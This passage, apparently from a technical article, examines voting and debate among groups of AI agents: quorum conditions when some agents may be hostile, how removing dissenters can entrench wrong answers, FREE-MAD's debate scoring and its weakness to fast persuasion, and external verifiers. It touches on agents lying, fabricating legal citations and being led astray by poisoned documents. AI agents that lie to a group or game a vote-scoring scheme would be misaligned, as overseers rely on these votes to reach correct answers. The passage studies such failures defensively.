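Suppose four of the seven agents wrongly answer C, three correctly answer B, and none of them is hostile. The operator assumes that up to two agents may be hostile and requires five votes, so the group reaches no decision. A detector then flags two of the B agents as outliers. The operator removes them and recalculates the quorum for a group of five, which is four. C has four votes, so the group now adopts the wrong answer.

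EBFT explains the failure with two conditions on the quorum q. The condition 2q − n > f lets the quorum shrink as members leave, but q > f + e does not, because removing a dissenter leaves every mistaken vote in place. An operator who removes agents merely for being unusual should therefore keep the quorum above f + e, even if more debates end without an answer.

Under a plain majority vote, removing agents that have already been outvoted doesn't change the immediate result. But if the debate continues, the remaining agents no longer receive the argument that might have changed their answers. The harm can also build up over many questions, because a counter that adds up flags will give a bad record to an agent that is often right when the others are wrong, which is the agent a group prone to shared errors most needs.

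A dissenting model is not necessarily right either. In Manrique and colleagues' tests, the majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, and any model that disagreed with it on those questions was wrong. A lone dissent is a reason to recheck the question before removing any agent.

### Letting a minority win

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FREE-MAD*, choose the answer by scoring the whole debate instead of counting the last round. Each agent's first answer earns 20 points. In later rounds, an agent that keeps its answer adds another 20 points to it, while one that switches takes 25 points from its old answer and adds 30 to its new one. Points from the second round count for half and those from the third for a third, because agents are more likely to be following the crowd by then. These are the running totals for the original seven-agent debate:

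| After round | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | 120 | 75 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 131.7 | 105 | 7.5 |

B wins, although C leads the final vote four to three. But the method does not protect against faster persuasion. If agent 4 had switched in round two and agent 3 in round three, C would have won by about 127 points to 103. The scoring counts a switch as evidence that the new answer is better, so it rewards agents that persuade others. A simple vote over the first answers would have chosen B in both cases.

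Cui and colleagues combined the scoring with a prompt that told agents to look for flaws in the others' reasoning and to change their minds only if their own answer was clearly wrong. On eight sets of questions, they report an average accuracy of 64.4% after one round of discussion, compared with 54.1% for a standard debate. Most of the gain came from the scoring, which reached 61.4% by itself, while the prompt with an ordinary majority vote reached 55.7%.

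Cui and colleagues' groups mixed a weak model with a much stronger one. This probably suits the scoring, because when the weak model switches answers, it will often switch to the strong model's better one. The prompt to resist the majority helped mainly on maths. The scoring worked better without it on questions of logic and specialist knowledge, and Cui and colleagues suggest that agents without the relevant knowledge switch more or less at random when told to resist. Their security test only cut some agents off from the others' messages, so it does not show how well the method works when agents lie.

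### Checks from outside the group

The theorem about counting votes does not apply if the program has other evidence of whether an answer is true. He and Yu list an exact test of validity, a trusted verifier and independently justified evidence as possibilities. The program can run code against tests, give a formal proof to a proof checker or look up the text of a law. One correct agent can then win against six, because the program no longer has to count how many agents agree. It makes sense to try such a check before removing a dissenter.

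The program should do the checking itself, because agents are unreliable about their own sources. In the answers that Manrique and colleagues examined, only about half of the legal rules that models cited were correct, and the rest were the wrong rule or did not exist. Access to documents helps, but commercial legal tools that search documents before answering were still wrong between 17% and 33% of the time in an American study that Manrique and colleagues cite. If every agent reads the same outdated or poisoned document, the search can lead them all to the same error.

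A check also covers only what its designers thought to test. The fixed policy rules in the *Semantic Quorum Assurance* experiment rejected few safe changes, but they let through about a third of the unsafe ones because they could not account for circumstances. For example, deleting old backup files is routine, but it is unsafe if they are the only copies left.

An operator sometimes has to act before anyone can check the answer, as with a forecast. The operator must then rely on an estimate of e from past questions, which may not resemble the new one.
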